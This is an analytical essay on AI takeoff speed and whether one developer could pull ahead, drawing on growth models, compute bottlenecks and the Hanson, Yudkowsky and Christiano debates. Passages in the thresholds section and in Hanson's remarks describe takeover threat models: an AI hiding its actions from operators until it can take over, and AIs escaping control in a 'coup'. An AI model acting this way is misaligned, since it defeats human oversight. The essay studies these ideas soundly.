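Several researchers have recently tried to estimate the size of the returns in a case close to Yudkowsky's, in which AI improves without new chips. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, ask what would happen if AI took over all the research and engineering at an AI company while its hardware stayed the same. They call it a software intelligence explosion if progress then keeps accelerating. This would not require a sudden jump in ability, because ordinary software improvements already come quickly. Between 2012 and 2017, the computing power needed to run a leading image-recognition program with the same results fell by a factor of 18. After full automation, a company that made its AI twice as efficient could run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips.

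Improvements also get harder to find, so more researchers need not mean faster progress. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, whose co-authors include Eth and Davidson, describe the balance with this equation:

*dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ*

*A* is the quality of the software and *E* is the amount of research labour. *λ* measures how much extra labour helps, and *β* measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. After full automation the AI supplies all the labour, so *E* grows in proportion to *A*, and the growth rate of *A* is proportional to *A^(λ−β)*. The returns to research effort are *r = λ/β*. Progress accelerates if *r* is above 1 (*λ > β*), continues at a constant percentage rate if *r* is exactly 1, and slows down if *r* is below 1.

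The best estimates come from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025). Chan and colleagues report that its central estimates for three areas of AI research lie between 1.2 and 1.9. On average, *λ* is 1.40 and *β* is 1.01, which means that each doubling of software quality takes about 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, nine doublings take about 17 months. By then, progress that now takes a year would take about five weeks.

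These estimates are very uncertain. For two of the three areas, the 90% interval extends well below 1. The data come from years when computing power was growing rapidly, and some of the apparent software gains may have depended on the extra hardware, which would make *r* look too high. But most estimates leave out improvements developers make after a model's main training, which would make *r* look too low.

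The equation also weakens Yudkowsky's claim that self-improvement must fizzle or explode. He was right that *r* is unlikely to be exactly 1, but values close to 1 behave much like 1 for a long time. If *λ* were 0.1 larger than *β*, each doubling would take about 93% as long as the one before. Software would have to become a thousand times better before the pace of progress doubled. If the first doubling took the same 4.5 months, that would take almost three years.

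Takeoff speed also depends on how long each round of improvement takes. Training a leading model can take three months or more, but in the calculation by Chan and colleagues, the third doubling takes only about 2.6 months and the ninth about two weeks. That schedule works only if developers shorten training or improve existing models without retraining them from scratch. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) calls the time for one trip around the loop the generation time. He shows that growth cannot reach infinity at a finite date unless the generation time rapidly approaches zero, although growth can still be faster than exponential. In the uranium pile, the same average yield gave a doubling time of either two minutes or a tenth of a second, depending on the generation time.

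A software explosion could still be fast by ordinary standards. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) guess that there is about a 60% chance it would fit more than three years' worth of progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance it would fit in more than ten years' worth. Yudkowsky's core argument allowed for a two-year takeoff, so estimates like these do not refute it. But they make his five-second illustration a poor guide, because a rival may easily make the same discovery within a year.

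### The shortage of computing power

The main objection to a software explosion is that AI research depends on experiments, which require computing power. Millions of AI researchers might spend most of their time waiting for chips. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) puts this in terms of a standard formula from economics:

*Y = [αK^ρ + (1−α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)*

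Here *Y* is the pace of software progress, *K* is computing power, *L* is research labour and *α* sets the relative importance of *K* and *L*. *ρ* measures how easily one can replace the other. If *ρ* is negative, *L^ρ* shrinks towards zero as labour grows, and progress approaches a ceiling. An estimate for American manufacturing implies a *ρ* of about −0.4. If AI research had the same *ρ* and both inputs were equally important, extra labour could make progress at most about six times as fast as it is now. The ceiling would be 32 times today's pace with a *ρ* of −0.2, and twice today's pace with a *ρ* of −1.

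The Forethought note argues that *ρ* is probably between −0.2 and 0 for AI research. Economists usually estimate *ρ* from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varies about twofold, whereas an intelligence explosion would change that ratio by several orders of magnitude. Their data also measure the effect of a factory hiring more workers, not the effect of workers becoming cleverer or thinking faster. Better algorithms also reduce the computing power each experiment needs, so a company could run more experiments on the same chips.

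A sceptic can answer that researchers learn what works only from experiments nearly as large as the leading models. The author replies that the world has been able to run fewer and fewer of these over the past ten years, because the largest training runs have grown faster than the total supply of computing power, yet progress in algorithms did not slow down. This reply is good but not decisive, because researchers had more computing power for smaller experiments every year, whereas in a software explosion the total would stay fixed. The author estimates a 10–40% chance of a software explosion in which software alone improves AI within a year as much as at least 100,000 times more computing power for training would have done.

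*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) shows how much depends on whether labour can replace computing power. If it can do so easily enough, a software explosion looks possible. Otherwise, there will be one only if progress would have exploded even with a constant number of human researchers, which nobody has observed. Chan and colleagues report that the limited evidence is against a software explosion if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, and that nobody yet knows whether they do. Ho and Whitfill found that counting computing power as an input cuts the returns to about a third, which puts them below 1. So the research behind the tenfold speed-up also supports a slowdown, depending on how one treats computing power.

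### Chips, factories and who controls them

Software-only growth matters for locality because it could give a company the short supply chain Yudkowsky was looking for. Chan and colleagues estimate that if AI reached expert level at today's running costs, a single leading developer could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers. Such companies now employ thousands. Anthropic has reported that the share of its research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. A company that could replace its whole research staff with AI might learn relatively little from anyone else's publications.

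*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) compares this with explosions that also need better chips or more chips. Its estimates of whether progress would accelerate exclude human obstacles such as regulation and war.

| Type of explosion | What AI automates | Longest delay | Chance that progress accelerates | Who has power over it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | AI research | Months, to train a new model | About 50% | Owners of existing chips and the best algorithms, most likely in the United States |
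| AI-technology | AI research and chip research | Many months, to produce a stock of new chips | About 75% | The same owners, and indirectly suppliers in countries such as Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands |
| Full-stack | All of this, and the building and running of chip factories | Years, to build new factories | About 90% | Many companies and countries, probably including China and the Gulf states |

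A company that needs only the chips it already owns can complete the whole loop without anyone else's cooperation. If it needs better chips, it has to deal with suppliers that can refuse, ask for something in return or also sell to its competitors. If it needs new factories, it also depends on mining, construction and energy, and its rivals have years to respond. Davidson and colleagues therefore expect a software explosion to concentrate power most, possibly in one company. But they also consider it the least likely of the three loops to accelerate. In one of their scenarios, a software explosion slows down after a gain of about a thousandfold, and further progress has to wait for chips. The leading company might lose much of its lead while it waited.

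Even a large software explosion need not be confined to one company. Ho and Whitfill measured research labour by counting everyone who had published in a field, so their estimates are of how fast a whole field improves when its members can read one another's work. A company that cut itself off would have to produce all that progress alone. Its rivals might also have similar stocks of chips and automate their own research a few weeks later, and then each would have its own explosion.

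## Shared capability gain and Hanson's argument

Hanson has expected since 2008 that growth will be extremely fast but that no single project will be able to keep it to itself. The result is close to this if several AI companies each automate their own research within a few weeks of one another. In *How Deviant Recent AI Progress Lumpiness* (2018), he writes that the main reason he sees to expect otherwise is that AI progress might be unusually "lumpy", arriving in a few large advances instead of many small ones. A team that made a large enough advance could jump well ahead of the others.

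### UberTool and Engelbart

Hanson began the 2008 debate with an imaginary company called UberTool (Hanson and Yudkowsky). The company has found a set of tools that help improve one another. It plans to spend millions on them, keep the main improvements to itself, and use each new version to make its tool developers more productive. It will stay secret until its costs are low enough to dominate most industries. Hanson asked what it would take to convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working. Tools often improve one another, but he counted at most three bursts of such improvement in human history that had a lasting effect on the world economy's growth rate.

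Hanson thought Engelbart had come closest to trying UberTool's plan. In 1968 Engelbart's team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, video conferencing and hypertext, long before most people used any of them. Few teams have had such a head start on such an important technology, but Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. Hanson doubted that Engelbart would have done much better even if he could have visited the future to see modern software. An effective tool needs thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users. Hanson asked why UberTool's plan, if it is unreasonable, would work for a small team of AIs.

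Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's feedback loop was too weak to sustain itself. The hard part of the work is thinking of good sentences and good designs, which happens in the user's brain, and Engelbart's software could not improve that. If Engelbart overestimated tenfold how much of the work of writing is struggling with the typewriter, he would expect his software to make writers 20% more productive when it really made them 2% more productive. The gains that did feed back would also shrink quickly. If a 50% improvement led to another of 10% and then one of 1%, the team would end up about 1.7 times as productive as before, which is far too little to compete with a world that has a thousand times as many brains. An AI that did the thinking itself could improve the thinking too.

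This is a good explanation of why Engelbart failed, but it addresses only half of Hanson's question, because the thousands of small insights could still be spread across many AI projects with equally strong loops.

### What lets one competitor pull ahead

Hanson also listed about fifteen factors that affect how far the best competitor gets ahead of the rest, whether the product is a lawnmower or an AI. These seem the most important ones for AI:

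- Competitors differ more if quality depends on a few crucial choices than if it depends on many small ones.
- They differ more if winning once makes it easier to win again.
- If a resource costs much less to seize and defend than it is worth, whoever grabs it first gains a further advantage.
- If competitors can find out about one another's work, they copy the best of it and the gap shrinks. Shared standards make copying easier.
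- If competitors need inputs from one another, some of the winner's gains go to its suppliers.
- With more competitors, the best is further ahead of the average but less far ahead of the second best.

If the quality of projects varies randomly along a bell curve, adding competitors tends to produce a better winner with a smaller lead. The best of ten projects will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean and 0.54 above the runner-up. With a hundred projects, the figures are about 2.5 and 0.36.

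Yudkowsky agreed with all of Hanson's factors and added several others, including how much the competitors' designs differ and how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its own work. He focused mostly on this last factor and on cumulative advantage. Hanson replied that he saw no reason AIs would have more cumulative advantage than human teams of toolmakers. So they agreed on which factors matter but not on how strong each would be for AI.

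Hanson particularly emphasizes the need for outside inputs. His 1999 essay "Dreams of Autarky" (excerpted in Hanson and Yudkowsky) argues that people who write about the future imagine far too much self-sufficiency. They picture space colonies that make everything they need, although such a colony would be easier to build in Antarctica and hardly anyone is interested in doing that. They also picture a nanofactory that handles its own quality control, waste management and repairs. Hanson thinks the idea of a local intelligence explosion makes the same mistake. Such an explosion would require a field in which progress depends only on advances within that field, a small group that can keep making those advances, and enough power in that one field to take over the world. He says that small isolated groups do become more capable over time, but that small groups that trade also improve and remain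 far ahead of them.

Yudkowsky pointed out that a typical computer does hard calculations on its own chips, even though it could cheaply send them to specialised machines elsewhere. He admitted that this proved nothing, and the example is weaker now that phones and laptops routinely send requests to AI models in distant data centres. Hanson's argument is much stronger for an intelligence explosion that needs new chips than for one that needs only better software.

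### First movers in earlier transitions

Hanson's other reason for expecting a shared gain is historical. In *Outside View of Singularity*, a 2008 post, he counts perhaps four occasions when growth suddenly sped up: the arrival of animal brains, humans, farming and industry. He thinks the first movers gained an advantage each time, but that this advantage shrank over time. Before any of these, our form of life seems to have wiped out all trace of any other on Earth. Farmers and industrialists had much smaller leads. Britain started the Industrial Revolution but gained little on the rest of Western Europe, though Western Europe as a whole gained a good deal on everyone else.

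One of the three reasons Hanson suggests is that information spreads more easily than it used to. A farmer can copy a neighbour's useful discovery, but when two lineages cannot share information, a discovery spreads mainly when its owners displace everyone else. Another reason is that people now depend on one another over larger distances, which makes it harder for a small group to displace its trading partners.

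The remaining reason is that fewer generations now fit into each doubling of the economy. Hanson's 2008 IEEE Spectrum article *Economics Of The Singularity* estimates that the hunter-gatherer population doubled about every 250,000 years, the farming population about every 900 years, and the industrial economy about every 15 years. At 25 years per generation, those doubling times span about 10,000 generations, 36 generations, and less than one generation. If others take some fixed fraction of a doubling time to catch up, the first mover's descendants have had fewer generations to outgrow them in each successive era.

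This last reason might support the opposite conclusion for AI, and Hanson acknowledges that it is sensitive to the length of a generation. If the economy doubled every month and an AI could copy itself in an hour, about 700 generations of copies would fit into one doubling. He considers the other two trends more robust. But a reader commented under his post that farming and industrial methods are hard to keep secret, while the owner of an AI can keep its code on a private server. For that reason, AI may leak less than farming did.

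Yudkowsky objected that a pattern produced by human brains need not continue once much faster minds existed. Hanson replied that economists' concepts are useful because they allow comparisons between events that differ in detail. He was not very confident in the pattern, and gave a probability of between a quarter and a half that it would not roughly continue. He gave a much lower probability, under 1%, to a single hand-coded AI suddenly becoming overwhelmingly powerful. If that event would count as a break in the pattern, it accounts for at most about 4% of the probability he gave to a break. Four past transitions are too few to justify such a low estimate on their own, so most of his confidence in it must come from his view of how innovation works.

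### Outpacing the rest of the world

Hanson explained this view in more detail in 2014, when he criticised Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. To take over the world, a project that starts with a tiny fraction of the world's resources has to innovate faster than everyone else combined. If it has a thousandth of the world's research effort, it must be about a thousand times as productive per unit of effort just to keep up with the rest. Using its tools to build better ones will not give it this advantage if tools elsewhere are improving in nearly the same way. The project can isolate itself so that nobody builds on its discoveries, but it then loses the revenue from selling them.

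Hanson thinks one brilliant discovery would not be enough, because he regards "intelligence" as a name for being good at many mental tasks. Brains and computers do these tasks by combining specialised parts, or modules. A system that is good at a wide range of tasks probably needs thousands of good modules, and one that could out-innovate the world would need thousands of much better ones. He thinks building them would take far more work than a project the size of those that built the first nuclear weapons or rockets could do. In nine years as an AI researcher, he never saw the choice between reasonable overall architectures make a huge difference. He compares the idea that a single project could succeed to someone in the year 1000 hearing that "industry" is coming and imagining a blacksmith forging it alone.

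Hanson's *How Lumpy AI Services?* (2019) adds an argument about the size of firms. Marx and Engels expected a few giant monopolists to eventually run the economy. Most economists now disagree, because a firm gains from making something itself only under certain conditions, such as when the work needs close coordination with the firm's main decisions or when a contract with a supplier is hard to write. Otherwise, smaller firms tend to be more efficient. Hanson sees a parallel in the work of the engineer Eric Drexler, who expects advanced AI to consist of many specialised services, often from separate firms. One of those services would develop the others.

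In the same post, Hanson quotes the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, who disagreed. Shah argued that if developers can train one system to do a whole task, it will work better than a system assembled from designed parts, as had already happened in computer vision and language processing. He therefore expected a single general AI to outperform a collection of services at most tasks once someone could build it. Hanson replied that even the best machine-learning systems had a lot of internal structure, and that much larger ones would need more.

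### General-purpose models

Language models have so far fit Shah's view better than Hanson's. When a developer trains a larger model on more text, the model usually gets better at translation, programming and answering legal questions all at once, without a separate team writing a module for each. Hanson's claim that a single project cannot raise a wide range of abilities together has therefore held up poorly. He was partly right about the nature of the work, since developers still make many small improvements to data, training methods and software.

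Training a leading AI model takes an enormous amount of computing power, which only a few companies can afford. This supports Hanson's case against a sudden takeover by a small project, such as a lone genius with a clever idea, but it weakens his arithmetic, because a large company needs a smaller advantage to match the rest of the world. Suppose one company owns 20% of the world's AI chips, and AI does all the research. The company would match everyone else combined if it got four times as much research out of each chip as they did. That advantage would still be remarkable, but much less so than a thousandfold one. However, several companies train similar models, and none has come close to outdoing the others combined.

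Hanson and Yudkowsky have also argued about AlphaGo Zero, a narrower system that Google DeepMind presented in 2017. It learned Go by playing against itself. Yudkowsky emphasised that it discarded everything people had learned about the game and still played better than before, and that it improved very quickly. He thought this fit his expectations much better than Hanson's. *How Deviant Recent AI Progress Lumpiness* compares the program to a big earthquake, which should not much change estimates of how often big earthquakes happen. Hanson allowed that two such advances in a row would be stronger evidence.

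He also suggested testing whether AI research is unusually lumpy by checking whether a few AI papers collect an unusually large share of the citations. Studies of other fields have found that citations follow nearly the same distribution everywhere, after adjusting for each field's average, and Hanson expected recent machine learning to fit this pattern. But he later added that citations might depend only on a paper's rank within its field, in which case the distribution would look the same however lumpy the research was. He thought this unlikely, but the test cannot settle much until someone rules it out. Another reader raised a problem that citations could not reveal even in principle. Many of the advances that led to the atomic bomb did not, by themselves, increase the size of the largest possible nuclear explosion. Combining them raised it from zero to about 22 kilotons.

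Hanson kept his view as language models improved. In a passage quoted in *Robin Hanson Asks Why Not Wait on AI Risk* (2022), he observed that machine-learning systems seemed relatively close to one another in ability and were improving gradually. He restated his position in *AI Risk Again* in March 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT. He still expected much faster growth after a transition of about a decade. He wrote that for one venture to take over, it would have to stop all others from using its key innovation throughout its explosive growth. Its AI would also have to manage enormous internal coordination problems and pursue its own plans instead of serving as a tool.

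Hanson's lack of alarm depends on there being many ventures, none of which has outgrown the rest. He compares AIs that escape their owners' control to managers who enrich themselves at their shareholders' expense, and thinks people could tolerate two or four times as much of this as they do today. An AI might occasionally take over its venture completely, in something like a coup, but humans as a whole would still do well if each venture were only a small part of the economy.

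In another essay that year, Hanson put the chance of a takeover by a self-improving AI at much less than one percent. He argued that few advances are very lumpy, few improve many abilities, and few powerful technologies are kept secret by one project for long, so a technology with all three features must be rarer still. If each feature had a probability of 10% and they were independent, the chance of all three would be 0.1%. But an advance that improves many abilities is likely to be a large one, and if those two features always came together, the chance would be 1%. The scenario he was estimating also requires the AI's goals to change radically without its owners noticing, so his estimate is not comparable to the one from 2008 and does not cover a company that pulls far ahead while keeping control of its AI.

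Hanson's forecasts of when human-level AI will arrive have held up poorly. AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019) reports that he thought it was probably at least a century away, and in 2023 he was still writing about the next few centuries. AI already does a substantial share of Anthropic's research with only high-level supervision. A wrong date doesn't by itself make him wrong about how widely the gains will spread. But both predictions rest partly on the belief that broad ability has to be built up from a very large number of separate advances, so evidence against that belief should reduce our confidence in both.

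### Expecting a winner

In "Total Tech Wars", one of his posts in Hanson and Yudkowsky, Hanson complains that people can start a technology war by expecting one. He notes that every new technology benefits some people more than others, so anyone can describe it as a battle. A group that does so may suppress dissent and put all its resources into winning, which gives its rivals good reason to do the same. He thinks people are too ready to see technology this way, and that governments have wasted a lot of money on races because they overestimated the advantage of being first.

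In a simple game that illustrates the mechanism, two projects each decide whether to share or hoard their advances. The table gives one project's payoff in invented units.

| | Rival shares | Rival hoards |
|---|---|---|
| Project shares | 10 | 0 |
| Project hoards | 8 | 5 |

If the project thinks its rival will share with probability *p*, sharing is worth 10*p* on average and hoarding is worth 5 + 3*p*, so sharing is better when *p* is above about 71%. If alarming talk lowers *p* from 80% to 60%, the project switches to hoarding even though the technology hasn't changed.

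Yudkowsky answered that AI is winner-take-all by nature. If he is right, the payoff for hoarding against a rival who shares might be 1,000 instead of 8. Hoarding would then be better at every value of *p*, and careful language would make no difference. Hanson asked why AI should be winner-take-all when most big technologies are not. That is a fair question, but Hanson's advice to talk less about war is useful only if he is right about the payoffs.

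### The emulation economy

Hanson has worked out in detail one example of fast growth without a single winner. He expected engineers to copy human brains before they understood minds well enough to write one from scratch. Building the first brain emulation might cost many billions of dollars, but the millionth copy might cost thousands or less. About two thirds of income in rich countries goes directly to wages, so a cheap substitute for workers would relieve the economy's most important shortage.

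According to IEEE Spectrum, Hanson predicted that output in this economy would double every week to every month. He based this on the last two transitions, each of which made growth 60 to 250 times as fast. But dividing today's doubling time of 15 years by those factors gives about three weeks to three months, which is closer to his 2023 forecast of a doubling every few months. At one doubling a month, the economy would grow about 4,000-fold in a year.

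He gives three causes for the speed. Factories could produce new workers much faster than parents and schools can raise them. The cost of those workers would fall as quickly as the cost of computing, which has long fallen faster than the economy has grown. And as computers made up more of the economy, more people and emulations would work on improving them. None of this requires machines smarter than humans, so the argument applies to any AI that can do most jobs. Human wages might fall below what people need to live on, but Hanson expects owners of property or shares to grow rich.

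Hanson explains in "Emulations Go Foom", another of the 2008 posts, why he expected many actors to share this growth. He considers a project with a 1% chance of success. If it cost a trillion dollars, hardly any investors would believe in it. Once the cost fell below a billion, dozens of groups would try, since a success worth more than $100 billion would justify the attempt. News of a working emulation would attract huge investment to competing projects. Hanson couldn't imagine many different ways to emulate a brain, so he thought competitors could copy the successful approach and the leader would be at most about a year ahead.

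The leader would then have to make its emulations cheaper. Hanson expected a few large savings, followed by thousands of small ones that rivals could also find. As soon as an emulation cost less than a well-paid professional, its owner would be strongly tempted to sell it, even at the risk of leaking the design. The owner would need the cooperation of regulators, suppliers and distributors, and customers might take months or years to reorganise their businesses. Different projects might be the first to make an emulation, the first to sell one and the first to make them very cheap. The winners might earn trillions, and the leading country might dominate the world as Britain once did, but each would still depend on trade with the rest.

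Shulman objected that emulations would make it much easier to form a cartel. The first project could scan a few experts who shared its aims, make millions of copies and run them at high speed. The copies could buy much of the world's computing hardware and improve their own design before anyone else had a comparable workforce. He also doubted that any American or Chinese president who understood the situation would leave such a project in private hands. A national project with loyal copies could then form a singleton.

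Hanson replied that profit-seeking companies would scan people chosen for their sanity and earning power, and would be unlikely to end up with fanatics. He also noted that twins fight and ideological movements split into factions. But Shulman had proposed regularly restoring the copies from saved versions and testing how experience changed their loyalties, which would limit disagreement without redesigning a human mind. In his next response, Hanson likened Shulman to Dr Strangelove and asked whether any social scientist found his claims plausible, but did not answer this point.

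Even a lead of a year could be dangerous if the emulations ran much faster than human brains. Hanson's picture avoids this problem if the first emulations cost more to run than human workers earn, because the leader would then spend its year cutting costs while others caught up. But he conceded in "Total Tech Wars" that the last breakthrough in modelling the brain might come when computers were already cheap. One group could then suddenly become enormously wealthy, and if it believed it was in a total war, it might use that wealth to gain an overwhelming military advantage.

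## Continuous progress and Christiano's argument

Christiano reaches a conclusion close to Hanson's with fewer assumptions. Hanson assumes that broad ability comes from a very large number of separate advances, while Christiano assumes only that progress is continuous. Under that assumption, each very capable AI system follows a slightly weaker one that had almost as large an effect on the world, so no group goes overnight from ordinary wealth to an overwhelming advantage.

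In his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano turns this into a testable prediction that world output will double in four years before it first doubles in one. He also expects an eight-year doubling before a two-year one. Even this "slow" takeoff would include four years of growth at about 19% a year, roughly five times the 3–4% rate when he discussed the prediction with Yudkowsky in 2021. He doubts that growth will jump from 3% a year to 3,000% without a period of around 30% growth in between. But according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, he still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

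### A weaker AI comes first

The argument's first premise is that a slightly weaker AI will come before a very powerful one. A worse version of almost anything is easier to make, so if many people are trying to make the better version, somebody will probably finish the worse one first. The second premise is that the weaker AI would change the world almost as much, with economic growth almost as fast and military capabilities almost as great. Christiano thinks the history of technology supports the argument, and that nuclear weapons are the biggest exception.

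He also argues from investors' incentives. Suppose a project can raise enough money to train an AI that could take over the world. Six months earlier, somebody could have raised half as much to train an AI that would transform the world but couldn't take it over, and collected six months of enormous profits. Investors would have to overlook that opportunity for the stronger system to appear without a weaker one before it.

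The same reasoning leads from continuity to a multipolar outcome. Suppose a developer builds the first AI that could defeat all the armies of 2018. If progress has been continuous and widely shared, the developer will face rivals whose AI is almost as good, not the armies of 2018. Christiano adds that anyone who had the weaker system first could have used it to gain a large military advantage and take the developer's property.

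However, "almost as good" can still mean a large gap if the rivals are some months behind. Christiano compares a 12-month lead in AI to having airplanes 30 years early. If output doubles in a year, it grows as much in that year as it would in about two decades at 3–4% a year.

### Similar parts, different effects

Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) is a transcript from September of that year in which Yudkowsky comments on the essay passage by passage and then discusses it with Christiano. He mostly accepts the first premise, that people will always be able to look back and find some earlier system that resembled the powerful one. But he thinks the earlier system could have 95% of the later one's technology but less than 10% of its effect. He points out that nobody launched a cryptocurrency with 95% of Bitcoin's ideas a year before Bitcoin and attracted a tenth as many transactions. AlphaGo,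 the DeepMind program that beat a leading Go player in 2016, consisted mostly of existing techniques but played far better than earlier programs.

Christiano replied that his claim was about what earlier systems could do, and that he had no strong view about shared technology. He also expects jumps mainly in areas where few people have invested much, and he thought Go was one of them.

Six days later, Christiano, Yudkowsky and Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, returned to the size of the jump in Go. Christiano first estimated that DeepMind's best Go program was about five years ahead of the previous trend. But Go programs had previously gained about 200 points a year on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results, and DeepMind rated its program about 3,200 points above the best program of 2012. That is sixteen years of progress in about five. After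 allowing for faster hardware and possible errors in the ratings, Christiano settled on about ten years ahead of the trend.

Christiano said in advance that AI research would be different from fields where few people had invested. This matters because a jump of ten years is large, and low investment would be a convenient excuse if he could apply it to any surprise. He expected AI research to attract so much money, perhaps trillions of dollars, that a company could no longer leap ahead just by being the first to take a problem seriously. He also said he would move towards Yudkowsky's view if total spending on AI research rose from $100 billion to $1 trillion in a single year.

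### Thresholds

Yudkowsky also argues that a small increase in ability can cause a large change in behaviour. He again compares this to a uranium pile, where the reaction dies away if each neutron produces an average of 0.999 new neutrons but keeps growing if the average is 1.001. Self-improvement might work the same way, so an AI just below the threshold would achieve almost nothing on its own.

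Another of his examples is deception. An AI that could hide 95% of what it was doing would expect its operators to catch it, so it would do nothing suspicious. An AI confident of hiding everything might try to take over, and people might not have been warned by an earlier small, failed attempt. Christiano did not respond to this example in the conversation. The example is a good objection to the idea that continuous progress guarantees a warning, but it does not show that there will be a single winner. If five developers had AIs of similar ability, all five AIs might become able to hide everything within a few weeks of one another.

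Christiano answered the neutron example by asking how long a given AI would need to "foom" without human help. He guessed that this time might halve each year. If so, an AI that needs two hours would arrive about 13 years after one that needs two years, and the slower one would have finished long before then. He expects AI to take over the work of improving AI once it can do that work about as fast as people can. If AI output had been doubling every year until then, the next two doublings might take six months and then three months.

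Yudkowsky agreed that the two-year AI would come before the two-hour one, but not that the gap would clearly be more than two years. Cotra suggested a more precise description of the disagreement. Below some level of ability, an AI would never foom, however long it ran. All three agreed that GPT-3, OpenAI's leading language model at the time, was below this level. At that level, the time needed drops from infinity to some finite number. Yudkowsky expected this number to be small, while Christiano expected it to start large and shrink gradually. Christiano said this was probably the main disagreement.

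Recent evidence favours Christiano so far. AI does a share of Anthropic's research with little supervision, which shows that it can contribute substantially to its own improvement well before it can do everything. But that share rose steeply within a few months, and we cannot tell from it how an AI would behave once it needed no help.

### Chimpanzees and humans

Yudkowsky's favourite example of a threshold is human evolution. He says chimpanzees have at least 95% of the brain technology that humans have, but far less than 10% of our effect on the world. If AI is similar, a developer might turn a fairly useless system into one that can do almost anything by adding a single missing piece.

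Christiano considers this the best argument for a fast takeoff, but he thinks the analogy is weak. Natural selection favoured chimpanzees that survived and reproduced, and being good at science or technology would hardly have helped with either. Because evolution had never optimised for these skills, a simple change to chimpanzees' brains could improve them enormously. AI developers, by contrast, are trying to make their systems useful. If a simple change made a system much more useful, they would look for it early and accept a slower or more expensive system to get it. The first AI with general abilities would then be weak and improve gradually.

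Yudkowsky replied that this explains why AI could develop differently but does not show that it will. Only a modest number of genetic changes separate humans from chimpanzees, and they improved our abilities in a huge range of fields at once. So some simple changes have very broad effects, whatever evolution was optimising for, and AI developers might find one. He admitted that the first general AI might well be less sophisticated than a chimpanzee's brain. But it might also be able to write code and do exact arithmetic, which our ancestors could not, and its developers could quickly give it a hundred times more computing power.

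Their disagreement depends partly on what changed in human evolution. Christiano guessed that it was mainly the number of neurons, since chimpanzees are already exceptionally clever and brains had been growing unusually fast among both primates and birds. Yudkowsky objected that elephant brains are three or four times as heavy as ours, and that large dinosaurs could have supported bigger brains more easily than our ancestors could. He concluded that our ancestors must have had better algorithms, which made extra brain tissue more useful to them. Cotra suggested that elephants have fewer connections between neurons, and that intelligence may not have been very useful to dinosaurs. Nobody in the discussion had calculated how quickly brains should have grown under either theory.

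Language models are better evidence than dinosaurs, because people built them to be useful. In 2021 Yudkowsky thought GPT-3 had very few applications. He compared it to a self-driving car that handles 99% of road situations, which is worth almost nothing. Christiano predicted that coding assistants would gradually improve and greatly speed up programming before AI became powerful enough to end the world. This prediction has held up well. Unlike chimpanzees, AI systems that still need supervision do a lot of valuable work. This weakens the claim that almost-human intelligence is almost useless, though it does not rule out a later jump.

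### A bet on mathematics

Christiano and Yudkowsky tried to find predictions on which they disagreed, but managed only one clear bet. Christiano's *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022) describes the bet, which was on whether an AI would be able to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, by the end of 2025. Christiano gave this a probability of 8% and Yudkowsky at least 16%. According to Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025), experimental models from Google and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems in 2025, just enough for gold, so Yudkowsky won.

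Christiano had written that losing the bet might raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%. But he also wrote that the bet was weak evidence about whether progress is continuous in crowded fields, since few people had invested in automated theorem proving. These statements fit together poorly, and the second seems closer to the truth. If one person gives an event an 8% chance and another gives it 16%, its occurrence should only double the odds in favour of the second person's view, even if the bet tested their views directly. Epoch AI adds that the five problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve. The medal is therefore stronger evidence that Christiano underestimated the pace of progress than that progress came in a jump.

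### Regulation and economic output

Yudkowsky's remaining objection is that regulation might keep economic growth low until very late. Scientists can already design a vaccine in a day, but getting permission to sell it takes much longer, so an AI that designed one in an hour would save little time. He made similar points about housing and self-driving cars. In his main scenario, world output grows at about 5% a year until a superintelligent AI suddenly kills everyone.

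Christiano replied that he expected explosive growth to start with things like factories, robots, solar panels and computer chips rather than housing or medicine. He doubted that every country would block that growth. Cotra noted that Google was already using AI to manage its own computers, and no regulator had prevented it. Yudkowsky conceded that growth in chip production could matter even if most of the economy stayed the same. If chip production were 2.5% of world output and quadrupled, total output would rise by only 7.5%, but AI developers would have four times as many new chips.

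Christiano also conceded that a hard takeoff was very likely if people were unwilling or unable to use AI to speed up AI research and then suddenly changed their minds. Barriers to using AI may therefore postpone a jump without preventing it.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who now leads the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argues that economic growth is the wrong way to measure takeoff. He is more interested in the point after which people can no longer influence how AI turns out, which he thinks will probably come before growth speeds up. For example, a company could keep its best AI for its own research and gain a dangerous lead without selling anything.

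Christiano's test also has an arithmetic problem. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* points out that AI may improve gradually but have little effect on total output until it is close to transforming the economy. Suppose AI produces 1% of world output and grows at a steady rate, while everything else grows by 3% a year. If the AI part triples every year, total output grows about 2.2-fold in the four years before the first one-year doubling begins, so the takeoff counts as slow. If the AI part grows tenfold every year, total output rises by only about 26% in the corresponding four years, so the takeoff counts as fast.

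Large differences in technology can also produce only small differences in output. If AI made half the things people buy ten times cheaper, people could buy about 1.8 times as much of everything with the same money. If it made those things ten thousand times cheaper, people could still buy only about twice as much, because the other half would cost as much as before.

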